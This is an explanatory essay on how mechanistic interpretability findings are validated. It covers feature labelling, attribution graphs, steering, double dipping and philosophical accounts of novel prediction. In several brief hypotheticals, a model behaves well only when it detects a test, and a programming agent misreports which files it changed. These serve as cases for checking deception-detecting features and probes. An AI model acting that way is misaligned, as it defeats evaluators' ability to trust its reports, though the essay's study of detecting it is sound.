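# Novel predictions of model behavior as validation of findings about a model's internals

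## How findings about a model's internals are checked, and where circular reasoning enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Developers design the procedure that trains a large language model, but nobody writes the algorithms the trained model runs, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. Their results, called internal findings here, are claims about what a model represents or computes, drawn from its activations or weights. For example, a finding might be that a pattern in a model's activations represents a toxic kind of character, or that a model completes a sentence about an athlete by combining two separate lines of computation.

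Researchers can check a finding about a model's internals against the model's behavior, but they usually arrive at the finding by watching behavior, so the check can look circular. One proposed solution is to test whether the finding correctly predicts behavior that nobody has yet observed. This draws on the view, held by many philosophers of science, that a theory deserves special credit when it correctly predicts something that nobody used in building it. Whether such predictions avoid the circularity depends on how researchers produce the findings and on what exactly is wrong with the circular reasoning.

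### Features, graphs, steering and probes

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which the model finally turns into a probability for each possible next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it put 65 percent of its probability on "basketball". The activations must encode the link between Jordan and basketball, but researchers are unlikely to find it in a single number, because individual artificial neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

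Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations (a fixed set of proportions among the numbers) that researchers tie to a concept, and the further the activations point that way, the more active the feature is. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that finds such directions by learning to reconstruct the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Because only a few can be active at once, many of these features, also called latents, match something a person can recognize. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing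 power.

An SAE describes activations but doesn't show how one feature gives rise to the next. Ameisen and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features reproduce the output of some of the model's processing steps. They substituted these features for those steps to build a replacement model, whose top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of a set of moderately hard prompts. To study a single prompt, the team added corrections for the replacement model's errors and froze the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, at their original values. These changes force the outputs to match exactly, but the team warns that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

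From this patched-up replacement they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on that one prompt. The influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two. The input to any feature is the sum of the arrows that arrive at it. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the team prunes it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while giving up about 20 percent of the behavior explained. For the Jordan prompt, what remains is two main routes. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

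Researchers test such a picture on the original model by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs and observing how the output changes. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the Michael Jordan features, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal and the sport features changed comparatively little. Suppressing the sport features also changed the score a great deal and the Michael Jordan features comparatively little, as one would expect if the two sets of features affect the output by parallel routes.

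To train a probe, the researcher first picks a concept, such as "this text is about an athlete", and gathers texts with and without it. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts a stricter standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. On that standard, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, if removing that information makes the model worse at its task, and if adding it where it doesn't belong makes the model err in the expected direction.

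### How a feature gets its name

An SAE or a transcoder produces features without labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. A person or another language model reads the passages and writes down what they seem to have in common. This is often hard to see for features in the middle of the model, so researchers also look at which next tokens the feature promotes and which other features it connects to. If the passages are about basketball and the promoted tokens are basketball words, they label the feature "basketball".

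This involves more judgment than the finished diagrams show. Ameisen and colleagues merged related features into groups by hand, because no automatic method produced the groupings they needed. One feature in their Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They kept it because it plays the relevant role on this prompt. That choice is defensible, but it means the group's name describes its role on that prompt and may describe little else.

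To confirm the label, the researcher shows the model more text about basketball, and the feature is active. The researcher then turns the feature up, and the model starts producing basketball words. Both results agree with the label, but that is expected, because the label was based on basketball passages and basketball words. The same results would also appear if the better label were "American team sports", "words that tend to follow an athlete's name", or something for which people have no word.

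Labels that pass this kind of check can still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. They also cite older work in which arbitrarily chosen directions were given plausible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A label can also be accurate about when a feature is active but misleading about what the feature does. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that the most selective features are often not the ones with the largest causal effect. Sharkey and colleagues criticize their field for regularly mistaking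 hypotheses for conclusions, and they judge a label by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behavior.

### Explanations fitted to what they explain

"Circular" can mean at least three things here. Researchers may fit a finding to a behavior and then credit the finding with explaining that behavior. They may trust behavioral tests because the results match their reading of the internals, and trust that reading because it matches the results. Or they may use the same data to select a feature and to measure its effect. These problems need different fixes, and one of them is arguably not circular.

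An explanation fitted to a model's behavior can be circular. Suppose a researcher says that a model answered "basketball" because its basketball features were active, but calls them basketball features because they are active when the model is about to produce "basketball". The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of reasoning with an example in which someone says the sea is rough today because Neptune is angry. Asked for evidence of Neptune's anger, the speaker points to the rough sea. Popper thought this explanation almost circular because the only evidence for it was the thing it was meant to explain. He called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduced it to deal with one difficulty and nobody could test it in any other way, and he demanded that a good explanation have testable consequences of its own.

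Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, replied that Popper had mistaken an explanation for a proof. A proof is circular when one statement supports a second that has already been used to support the first. In the conversation about the sea, the rough sea is evidence for Neptune's anger, but nobody offers Neptune's anger as evidence that the sea is rough, since both speakers can see that it is. The theory explains the fact and the fact supports the theory, which is not circular because explaining and supporting are different relations. Bamford adds that objecting to the form of the conversation would rule out any explanation given in it, including the correct one. If someone attributes broken china on the kitchen floor to a housemate's fit of anger, the explanation is not circular, even if the china is the only evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's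 *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) agrees with Bamford on this point.

Bamford does recognize circular explanations, in which the thing to be explained does the explaining. An old example is the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Opium does have this property, and the property may explain other things, such as why somebody missed a bus, but it cannot explain why opium puts people to sleep. A feature label can be circular in the same way. If "basketball feature" means only "the direction that is active when the model outputs 'basketball'", then citing it does not explain that output. If it means that the model identifies Jordan, uses this direction to arrive at his sport, and would answer differently without it, then the claim goes well beyond the behavior and could be false. The claim drawn from the Jordan graph is of this second kind, so Bamford's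 defense covers it.

This defense is limited, however, because an argument can avoid circularity and still be weak. Bamford does not claim that a rough sea is sufficient evidence for Neptune. He faults the reasoners Popper criticized for considering no alternative explanation and looking for no evidence beyond the fact they wanted to explain. A researcher with a plausible label and a few confirming examples can easily make both mistakes. The usual defect of a fitted explanation is therefore the lack of an independent test, meaning one whose result was not used to choose the explanation and could have contradicted it.

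An explanation can fit the result that suggested it and fail on the next case, as a steering experiment in *Circuit Tracing* shows. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They found one set of features that handled the last digit of the sum and another that handled its rough size. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. One possible explanation is that, without the 6, the model adds the 9 to itself, gets 18, and keeps the 8. If so, suppressing the final 9 should make it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. *Circuit Tracing* reports both results and advises readers to be skeptical of such number-matching. The broader claim, that the model computes the last digit and rough size separately, held up reasonably well under the interventions.

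### When behavior and internals support each other

Mutual support between behavioral tests and internal findings, however, can be circular by Bamford's own definition. Suppose a developer tests a model for honesty and the model passes, but a skeptic points out that the model might behave well only when it detects a test. The developer then examines a feature labeled "deception" and finds that it stayed inactive throughout the test. But the interpretability team had named the feature from transcripts that the behavioral tests flagged as dishonest, and had confirmed the name by checking that the feature was inactive on transcripts that passed. If the tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the feature may well miss it too, in which case the two will agree and both be wrong.

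Agreement between two imperfect instruments is often good evidence. If two thermometers from different makers both read 39 degrees, a fever is more likely, because both are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. The agreement loses its value if somebody adjusted one thermometer to match the other. Similarly, the more a feature's label was based on behavioral tests, the less evidence its agreement with those tests adds.

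More data of the same sort will not remove the circularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect the difficulty to construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Two researchers can accept the same numbers and significance tests and still disagree about what a feature stands for, because they interpret it using different theories. Anyone who uses an SAE also relies on a theory, since they assume that concepts lie along straight directions and that only a few are active at a time. Avoiding the circularity requires independent evidence. One option is to test the method on a case where the correct explanation is already known. Sharkey and colleagues mention small networks whose weights people set by hand, although success on a toy network is limited evidence about a large one. Another option is to use the internal finding to predict something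 that the behavioral tests had not already shown.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists ran into the remaining problem, circular analysis, well before interpretability researchers did. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticized "double dipping", which means using the same data set both to select measurements that look interesting and to show how interesting they are. Any selection favors measurements that chance has pushed in the desired direction, and the same chance effects are still present when the data are reused.

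Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who viewed pictures of objects and made one of two judgments about them. Following common practice, they used all the scans to pick out the spots in one brain region whose activity differed between conditions. After selecting the spots, they split the scans into one half for training a decoder and another for testing it. The decoder seemed to identify both the kind of object and the judgment with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then put random numbers through the same procedure and got equivalent results. When they selected the spots without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the judgment. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 percent but remained significant, so the judgment result was an artifact and the object result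 was real but exaggerated. They also found at least one analysis of this type in 57 (42 percent) of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were false, since the distortion may often have been small.

The same thing is easy to reproduce on paper with features. Imagine 40 prompts, 20 on which a model shows some behavior and 20 on which it does not, and 1,000 features that have nothing to do with that behavior. On each prompt each feature is on or off, as if by the toss of a coin. Count a match whenever the feature is on and the behavior occurs, or the feature is off and it does not. A typical feature matches on 20 of the 40 prompts. The probability that a given feature matches on 30 or more is

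P(X ≥ 30) = [C(40,30) + C(40,31) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900, where C(40,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 40. A researcher who had named that feature in advance would have every right to be impressed. With 1,000 features to choose from, though, one should expect about one to do this well, and the best of them will typically match on about 30 prompts. Written up without mention of the other 999, it looks like a feature that tracks the behavior with 75 percent accuracy.

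On 40 fresh prompts, the winning feature should match on about 20, and 96 percent of the time it will match on between 14 and 26. A feature that really had 75 percent accuracy would score around 30 again. Selection can also discard a feature that does track the behavior. If one such feature were added and matched on 28 of the first 40 prompts, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one useless feature beat it. A set of 1,000 features is also small for this field. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, and if 10 million features each matched at random half the time, the best would typically match on 36 of the 40 prompts. Real features overlap and are off most of the time, so these exact figures don't apply to them, but picking the best of many still tends to inflate the winner's score.

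*Circuit Tracing* has a mild form of this problem. To suppress a group of features, Ameisen and colleagues had to choose which layers to apply the change to, and for each group they chose the range that reduced the output's score the most. The reduction they showed did occur on that prompt, but as an estimate of how much the group matters in general, it is the most favorable of several measurements.

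Selecting on one set of prompts and testing on another removes the part of the problem that comes from chance, but it does less to catch a label that is systematically wrong. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) calls an analysis circular if it accepts a hypothesis after a test that would almost always have accepted it. The paper distinguishes hypotheses that have absorbed noise from those that merely redescribe something already known. Testing on new data exposes the noise, but researchers can detect redescription only by comparing the hypothesis with the best existing explanation. If the "basketball" feature actually detected the word "court", the result would still replicate on any number of new prompts about basketball games. To catch the mistake, researchers would have to choose prompts on which the two labels disagree, such as a paragraph about a court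 ruling or an account of a famous dunk that never uses the word "court".

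## What counts as a novel prediction from an internal finding

A researcher who tests the "basketball" feature on a story that describes a dunk but never mentions a court is already making a small prediction. Whether a correct prediction removes the circularity depends on several separate assumptions.

Suppose a team studies how a model answers programming questions. They find a feature that is active when the user makes elementary mistakes, label it "the user is a beginner", and conclude that the model relies on it to adjust how simply it explains things. They then make a prediction nobody has tested, that the model will also simplify its tax advice when a user confuses a tax credit with a deduction (behavior B). If it does, the team can argue as follows.

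1. The team fixed the finding without using B.
2. B would have been unlikely if the finding were false.
3. The success credits the mechanism that the finding describes, and not something merely correlated with it.
4. The team observed B by means that do not rely on the finding.

Therefore, B supports the finding, and the support is not circular.

This is the argument from novel prediction, and every premise could fail here. The team might have chosen the word "beginner" after reading some tax conversations. A model trained to be helpful might simplify its answer for a confused user whether or not it has such a feature. The feature might respond to short, badly punctuated messages, which beginners often write, and then the prediction would come true for the wrong reason. *Bayesian “No Miracles Argument” and the priors of truth* gives a cruder example. Someone who believes that Zeus sends rain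 whenever the barometer is low will predict rain correctly, but the success supports only the link between the barometer and the rain. If the team judged the answer "simple" because the beginner feature was active, they would have measured nothing new. Counting the long sentences in the answer would avoid that problem.

Premises 1 and 4 keep the argument from being circular. Premises 2 and 3 determine how much evidence a non-circular success provides, and for what. Later sections test premises 2, 3 and 4 against published experiments. Premise 1 is harder to check than it looks. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what it means to build a theory without using a fact, and two episodes from the history of physics show why.

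### Mercury's orbit and Fresnel's white spot

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts slightly over time. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 seconds of arc of this shift per century, but astronomers had long known that this left 45 seconds, give or take 5, unexplained. In 1907, Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain the remainder with a relativistic treatment of gravitation.

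Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, reconstruct what happened next. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the effect from the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory, a preliminary version of general relativity. They first got 1,821 seconds because they had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large. With the right mass, the theory gives 18. Einstein kept quiet about this and kept working on the theory. In November 1915 he replaced its equations, and on November 18 he told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that the new theory gave 43 seconds. Ten days later, in a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, he listed the 18-second result among his reasons for abandoning the draft theory.

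The other episode dates from 1819, when a jury in Paris was considering Augustin Fresnel's theory that light consists of waves. Siméon Poisson showed that the theory implied a bright spot at the center of a small round disc's shadow, a strange consequence that Fresnel had not suspected. François Arago, a member of the jury, tried the experiment and found the spot.

### What "without using" can mean

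Under the oldest definition, temporal novelty, a prediction is novel if nobody knew the result when the theorist constructed the theory. Popper and his successor Imre Lakatos both used this definition. The white spot meets it, but Mercury's perihelion shift does not. Many philosophers found this hard to accept because it makes the strength of the evidence depend on when somebody happened to look. If astronomers had overlooked Mercury's extra shift until 1916, the same equations and the same 43 seconds would have been stronger evidence.

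In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it did not belong to the problem the theorist was trying to solve, and gave Mercury's perihelion as an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gardner later pointed out that Zahar had treated two ideas as one. Gardner called Zahar's definition problem-novelty. The perihelion doesn't seem to meet that definition, because Einstein had wanted to explain it since 1907. Zahar's example instead illustrates use-novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not build the theory to fit the fact. The same distinction applies to the beginner feature. If a team sets out to explain why models simplify their answers, all simplification is part of its problem, including the tax advice it never looked at. The tax advice is therefore use-novel but not problem-novel.

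Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, observe that philosophers now use "novel prediction" to mean roughly use-novelty, but add that use-novelty is harder to establish than temporal novelty. Mercury is a good illustration. Einstein's letter to Sommerfeld shows that the perihelion gave him a reason to drop the old equations, but not that he shaped the new ones to fit it. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes the change of 1915 as a move to general covariance, the requirement that the equations keep the same form in every coordinate system. The resulting theory also had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to get 43. So he may have used the perihelion to reject the old theory but not to construct the new one, although scholars still disagree about the case.

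The records of what Einstein used could easily have been less complete. Historians learned of the 1913 calculation only in the late 1980s, when the Einstein Papers Project obtained a copy of the manuscript from Besso's descendants. Janssen and Renn think Einstein himself would almost certainly have thrown it away. Zahar was writing about what Einstein used more than a decade before historians could see the manuscript. Gardner suggested asking instead whether the theorist knew the fact, since someone who knows a fact may fit a theory to it without noticing. That rule would be harsh for interpretability researchers, who often spend months talking to a model before they look inside it.

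Other philosophers objected that none of this biography should matter. Jarrett Leplin could not see how a theorist's hopes and intentions affect the standing of the theory. John Worrall's mature view asks instead whether the theorist *needed* the fact to build the theory. A fact is novel for a theory if some reasonable route to the theory does not presuppose it, even if the theorist took a different route. For example, the wave theory does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. If physicists work it out from the pattern of light and dark bands that the lamp produces, they have needed that pattern to complete the theory, so the pattern is not novel for it. Worrall thinks the white spot supported the theory because it followed from the basic idea that light is a wave, and that it made no difference that nobody had seen the spot before. Einstein seems to have thought that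 he did not need the perihelion either. He wrote to the physicist Max Born in 1952 that his gravitational equations would be convincing even without it.

Eric Barnes defines novelty by why people endorse a theory rather than how they construct it. Under his definition, called endorsement novelty, a result is novel for a person who publicly gives the theory a high probability based on evidence that excludes that result. This suits interpretability fairly well, since labels often begin as hunches. A researcher might think of the label "beginner" after seeing a single odd tax conversation, but endorse it based only on the programming data. Barnes would then count the tax result as novel. He also treats prediction as a matter of degree, because a researcher who is very confident in the label predicts its consequences more firmly than one who merely finds it plausible.

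Leplin's definition has two conditions. The independence condition, which is close to Worrall's idea, requires that one can adequately reconstruct the reasoning behind the theory without citing the result. The uniqueness condition requires that, when the theory first predicts the result, no alternative theory gives a viable reason to expect it. In Mercury's case, Newtonian mechanics gave no such reason, but Paul Gerber had proposed an explanation of the perihelion that did not use general relativity. Einstein dismissed Gerber's proposal, but whether the result meets the uniqueness condition depends on whether that proposal was viable. Richard Healey objected to the independence condition, arguing that the weakest premises from which one can derive a theory may always mention the result as one half of an "either/or" statement, in which case no result would ever be novel. Husain Sarkar and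 James Ladyman objected to the uniqueness condition, asking why a rival theory should count against the result's novelty if it is proposed the day before the prediction but not the day after.

Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, leaves out the history. What is now called functional novelty requires that the theorist made no essential use of the result, that the result is improbable given what people otherwise believed, and that it differs in kind from the data the theorist did use. The last two conditions come in degrees. The white spot was very improbable, since the middle of a shadow is the last place most people would look for light. It was less different in kind, because Fresnel's theory was already about the patterns light makes at the edges of obstacles.

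Alai's definition and Leplin's uniqueness condition both go beyond premise 1 by including part of premise 2, that the behavior would have been unlikely if the finding were false. Keeping the premises separate makes it easier to see which one a prediction fails. For almost any finding, the prediction that a model will answer the next question in grammatical English satisfies premise 1, but it gives the finding no support because it fails premise 2. Premise 1 requires only that the researchers neither needed nor used B when they settled on the finding. Some philosophers deny that even this matters once premise 2 holds, and the next section covers that dispute.

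### Which kind of novelty each circularity calls for

Guarding against double dipping requires the least novelty, because testing on other prompts of the same type is enough to expose a feature that was selected by chance. The behavior can already be known and the prompts can be years old, as long as nobody used them to choose the feature. This is use-novelty applied to individual data points.

An explanation should be tested on a kind of behavior that the researchers did not use to arrive at it, preferably one for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled one of the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. From text examples alone, they took it to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Under either label, the feature should respond to 36 + 59 and to any other problem with those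 final digits. Only the mistaken label implies that it should also respond to 27 + 18, whose sum ends in 5 too. The team could catch such errors because there are only 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, and they could plot each feature's activity on all of them. They suspect that their labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusing harmful requests, are much worse.

The hardest circularity to avoid arises when behavioral tests and internal findings are each used to support the other. If researchers labeled a feature "deception" on the basis of honesty tests, new transcripts of the same sort will only show that the feature and the tests still agree. The relevant requirement here is Alai's, that the new evidence differ in kind from the old. If the honesty tests consist of factual questions, the team might use the feature to predict when a model working as a programming agent will misreport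 which files it changed. They could then check the prediction against the record of file changes, which doesn't depend on the feature or the honesty tests.

Temporal novelty is not needed to avoid any of the three circularities, but it is useful because outsiders can verify it. Douglas and Magnus imagine three scientists: one predicts a result and then tests it, another adjusts her theory to a result she already has, and a third secretly collects the result, adjusts her theory to it, and then announces a "prediction". In astronomy, a publication date normally rules out the third scientist's deception, because nobody can observe next year's eclipse in advance. A date is much weaker evidence of a real prediction about an existing language model, because anyone with access can run a prompt in seconds, look at the answer and delete it. It is stronger evidence if the model does not exist yet,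 or if the people who make the prediction have no access to the model.

A date also helps only if the researchers have committed to everything they could later adjust, including the label, the features grouped under it and the level of activity that counts as "active". If the tax advice came out no simpler, a team that had committed only to a "beginner" feature could decide that the feature meant "beginner programmer".

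### Explanations and readings of the same input

An attribution graph can surprise researchers without being a novel prediction of the model's behavior. To make a graph, they run a prompt, see which token the model produces, and trace the influences backward from that token. However convincing the graph is, it explains an output they already had. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they expected the model to improvise each line but found that it had candidate rhymes active before the line began. The surprise is good evidence that they were not simply reading their expectations into the graph, but the finding does not yet predict anything the model does.

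A probe can classify an answer as deceptive before the model has written a word, but this reading is a prediction only if the developer checks by other means whether the answer is deceptive. If she counts the reading as evidence of deception, she violates premise 4, because she is using the finding to establish the behavior and cannot also use the behavior to support the finding. Even when she checks the answer independently, a correct prediction mostly supports the probe's accuracy as a classifier. The prompt may contain an instruction to lie, and a probe that detects such instructions would do just as well as one that detects an intention to deceive. A prediction from the finding itself would state in advance which kinds of prompt will lead the model to deceive and which will not.

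### Steering and the Dallas example

Steering results are much harder to tell apart from behavioral predictions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then Austin as its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" promoted features for "Texas", and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

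The team then tried to disrupt the route by suppressing features. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

Next they ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, which the model completed with "Sacramento", and identified the "California" features. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features instead. The model answered "Sacramento".

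There is a good case for counting the "Sacramento" result as a novel prediction of some kind. The team picked the cases to study before trying any interventions, and chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects. "Sacramento" is also a very specific answer, which a model would be unlikely to give if it were merely damaged or had only memorized a sentence about Dallas.

Even so, the result concerns a model that the researchers have altered. Without intervention, Claude's California features are not active when it reads a question about Dallas. The swap shows that these features can change the answer, which is strong causal evidence, but predicting how the unaltered model will respond to a new question requires a further inference. A behavioral prediction from the same finding would concern the unaltered model. For example, if the model wrongly identifies a small town as being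 in Kansas, it should name the capital of Kansas when asked for the capital of the town's state.

The swap also leaves some doubt about the mechanism. The team took the California features from a prompt that ended in "Sacramento". If some of those features promote the word "Sacramento" directly, the swap would work even if the model never combined "California" with "capital". The experiment that suppressed the capital features is evidence against this, but it used the Texas prompt. A better test would activate the same California features in a question about the state's largest city and check whether the model answers "Los Angeles".

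Researchers also choose how strongly to steer. Ameisen and colleagues describe their steering strengths as somewhat ad hoc. Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, and when they add a feature they often use a level well above its usual one. In one experiment, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the team suppressed a feature for writing the letter A in the acronym. This had little effect at a strength of −1 but did have an effect at −5. They explained the difficulty by noting that this group contained a single feature while another contained six, but a test is difficult to fail if the researcher may always increase the strength. When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for places that are not U.S. states on the Dallas prompt, they also sometimes had to steer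 harder before the answer changed. Their explanation, that such places fit less naturally into the circuit for states, may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The content of the answer protects the swap against this worry. Pushing a model hard enough in almost any direction will eventually stop it from producing "Austin", but very few directions will make it produce "Sacramento".

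### Effects that the patching method guarantees

Some of the effects in these experiments were guaranteed by how the team intervenes. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to many later layers. If researchers simply added the feature's direction at each of those layers, they could count its effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer, calculate in advance what the model's processing steps up to that layer would output with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The model computes freely only after the intervention layer, and its attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

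Consider a source feature *s* that acts directly on a target feature *t* inside the held range. The graph gives its influence as A(s→t), the source's activity a(s) times the connection strength w(s→t). If the researchers flip the sign of a(s), its activity changes by −2a(s), and the input to *t* changes by

−2a(s) × w(s→t) = −2A(s→t).

Lindsey and colleagues call this part of the validation trivial because they could have worked out the result from the graph without running the experiment. The intervention uses the same connection strength as the graph, and nothing else in the model can respond while the processing steps are fixed.

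Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making a certain word more likely. Suppressing A weakens B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the informative test is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely. That depends on how the model itself computes. The graph can be wrong here because a mechanism missing from it may swamp the effect, or because the indirect route through B may exist only in the replacement model. The choice of intervention layer determines which effects can be tested. If A is in layer 1 and the intervention layer is 5, the change can reach a feature in layer 3, but the fixed values at layers 4 and 5 will partly or wholly overwrite that feature's later effects.

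In the Dallas experiment, the weakening of the "Texas" features may be partly guaranteed, depending on the layers involved, but the switch to other state capitals is not. Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important validation because outputs are easy to interpret and free of these artifacts. Premise 4 gives another reason. Observing that "Texas" has weakened requires using the transcoder and trusting the label, while reading "Sacramento" in the output requires neither.

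### Predictions about other internals

The same considerations apply when researchers use one internal finding to predict another. Ameisen and colleagues did this on a larger scale with graphs for 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, recorded how the downstream features changed, and compared those changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse.

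That result is respectable, though the guaranteed direct effects probably account for some of it. The team also compared how the replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on its near neighbors than for its distant effects, which often include the model's behavior.

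A graph could pass all of these tests even if its features are mislabeled. The tests measure whether one direction in the activations influences another by the expected amount, which doesn't depend on how either is labeled. Suppose a developer labels a feature "deception" based on flawed honesty tests, then correctly predicts that suppressing it will weaken a second feature labeled "concealment". If she chose the second label using transcripts of the same honesty tests, she would learn more about how the two features are connected, but not whether either has anything to do with deception.

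## Why a successful prediction may support a theory more than a fitted explanation

Philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries about whether it matters that somebody used a result to build the theory it supports. Howson (1989), in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Johann Balmer used the measured wavelengths of some lines in the spectrum of hydrogen to construct a formula that generates them. The formula also generates other lines, which Balmer did not know about. Hempel asked whether these other lines would support the formula any less if Balmer had known about them from the start and constructed the same formula. Predictivists are inclined to say that they would, even though the formula and the measurements would be the same. Their opponents see no reason why the support would be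 weaker.

### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

Many scientists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained their observations by supposing that unobservable things existed, and critics pointed out that anyone can adjust such a hypothesis until it fits. William Whewell and John Herschel thought that a hypothesis could overcome this objection by correctly predicting phenomena nobody had yet seen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell held that a theory that got a surprising prediction right had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance.

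In 1843, John Stuart Mill dismissed successful predictions as "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", who, he said, trust science only because its prophecies keep coming true. He found it strange that scientific thinkers should reason the same way.

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and tried to explain why it seems real. A scientist who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge, while one who builds a hypothesis from the data may have no other reason to believe it. If both hypotheses fit, the first is better supported, but only because of that earlier knowledge. Keynes thought that if the first hypothesis was just a guess, it gets no extra support from having been proposed before the data were seen.

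Eric Barnes, who defines novelty by why people endorse a theory, agrees that predictors usually have such reasons but adds that a successful prediction also supports those reasons. Suppose a geologist predicts oil beneath a valley because of her views about how the valley formed. If drillers find oil, her views become more credible, and they may have implications for other valleys. A colleague who says there is oil only after the drillers find it has not tested any views of his own.

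### Strong and weak predictivism

The most extreme predictivists hold that evidence used to build a theory gives it no support. Ronald Giere defended this view in the 1980s, arguing that such evidence had no chance of refuting the theory. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, gives a counterexample. Someone takes all the balls out of an urn, counts the black and white ones, and concludes that the urn held white balls in that proportion. The hypothesis is based on the count, and the count proves it. A random sample can support a hypothesis based on it almost as strongly. If 620 of 1,000 random draws are black, they strongly support the hypothesis that about 62 percent of the balls are black, even though they also suggested it.

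On the extreme view, improving a theory can also remove its support, as Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted many results, and its author then amends it to cover one more without losing the others. She designed the amended theory to fit all of them, so on the extreme view it has no support, while the less adequate original keeps all of its support.

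Most of the current debate is between milder positions. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself, so a result always supports a theory more if the theory predicted it, other things being equal. Weak predictivists hold that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible. Predictivists also differ on scope. Global predictivists think prediction is always better, while local predictivists think it is better only in some circumstances.

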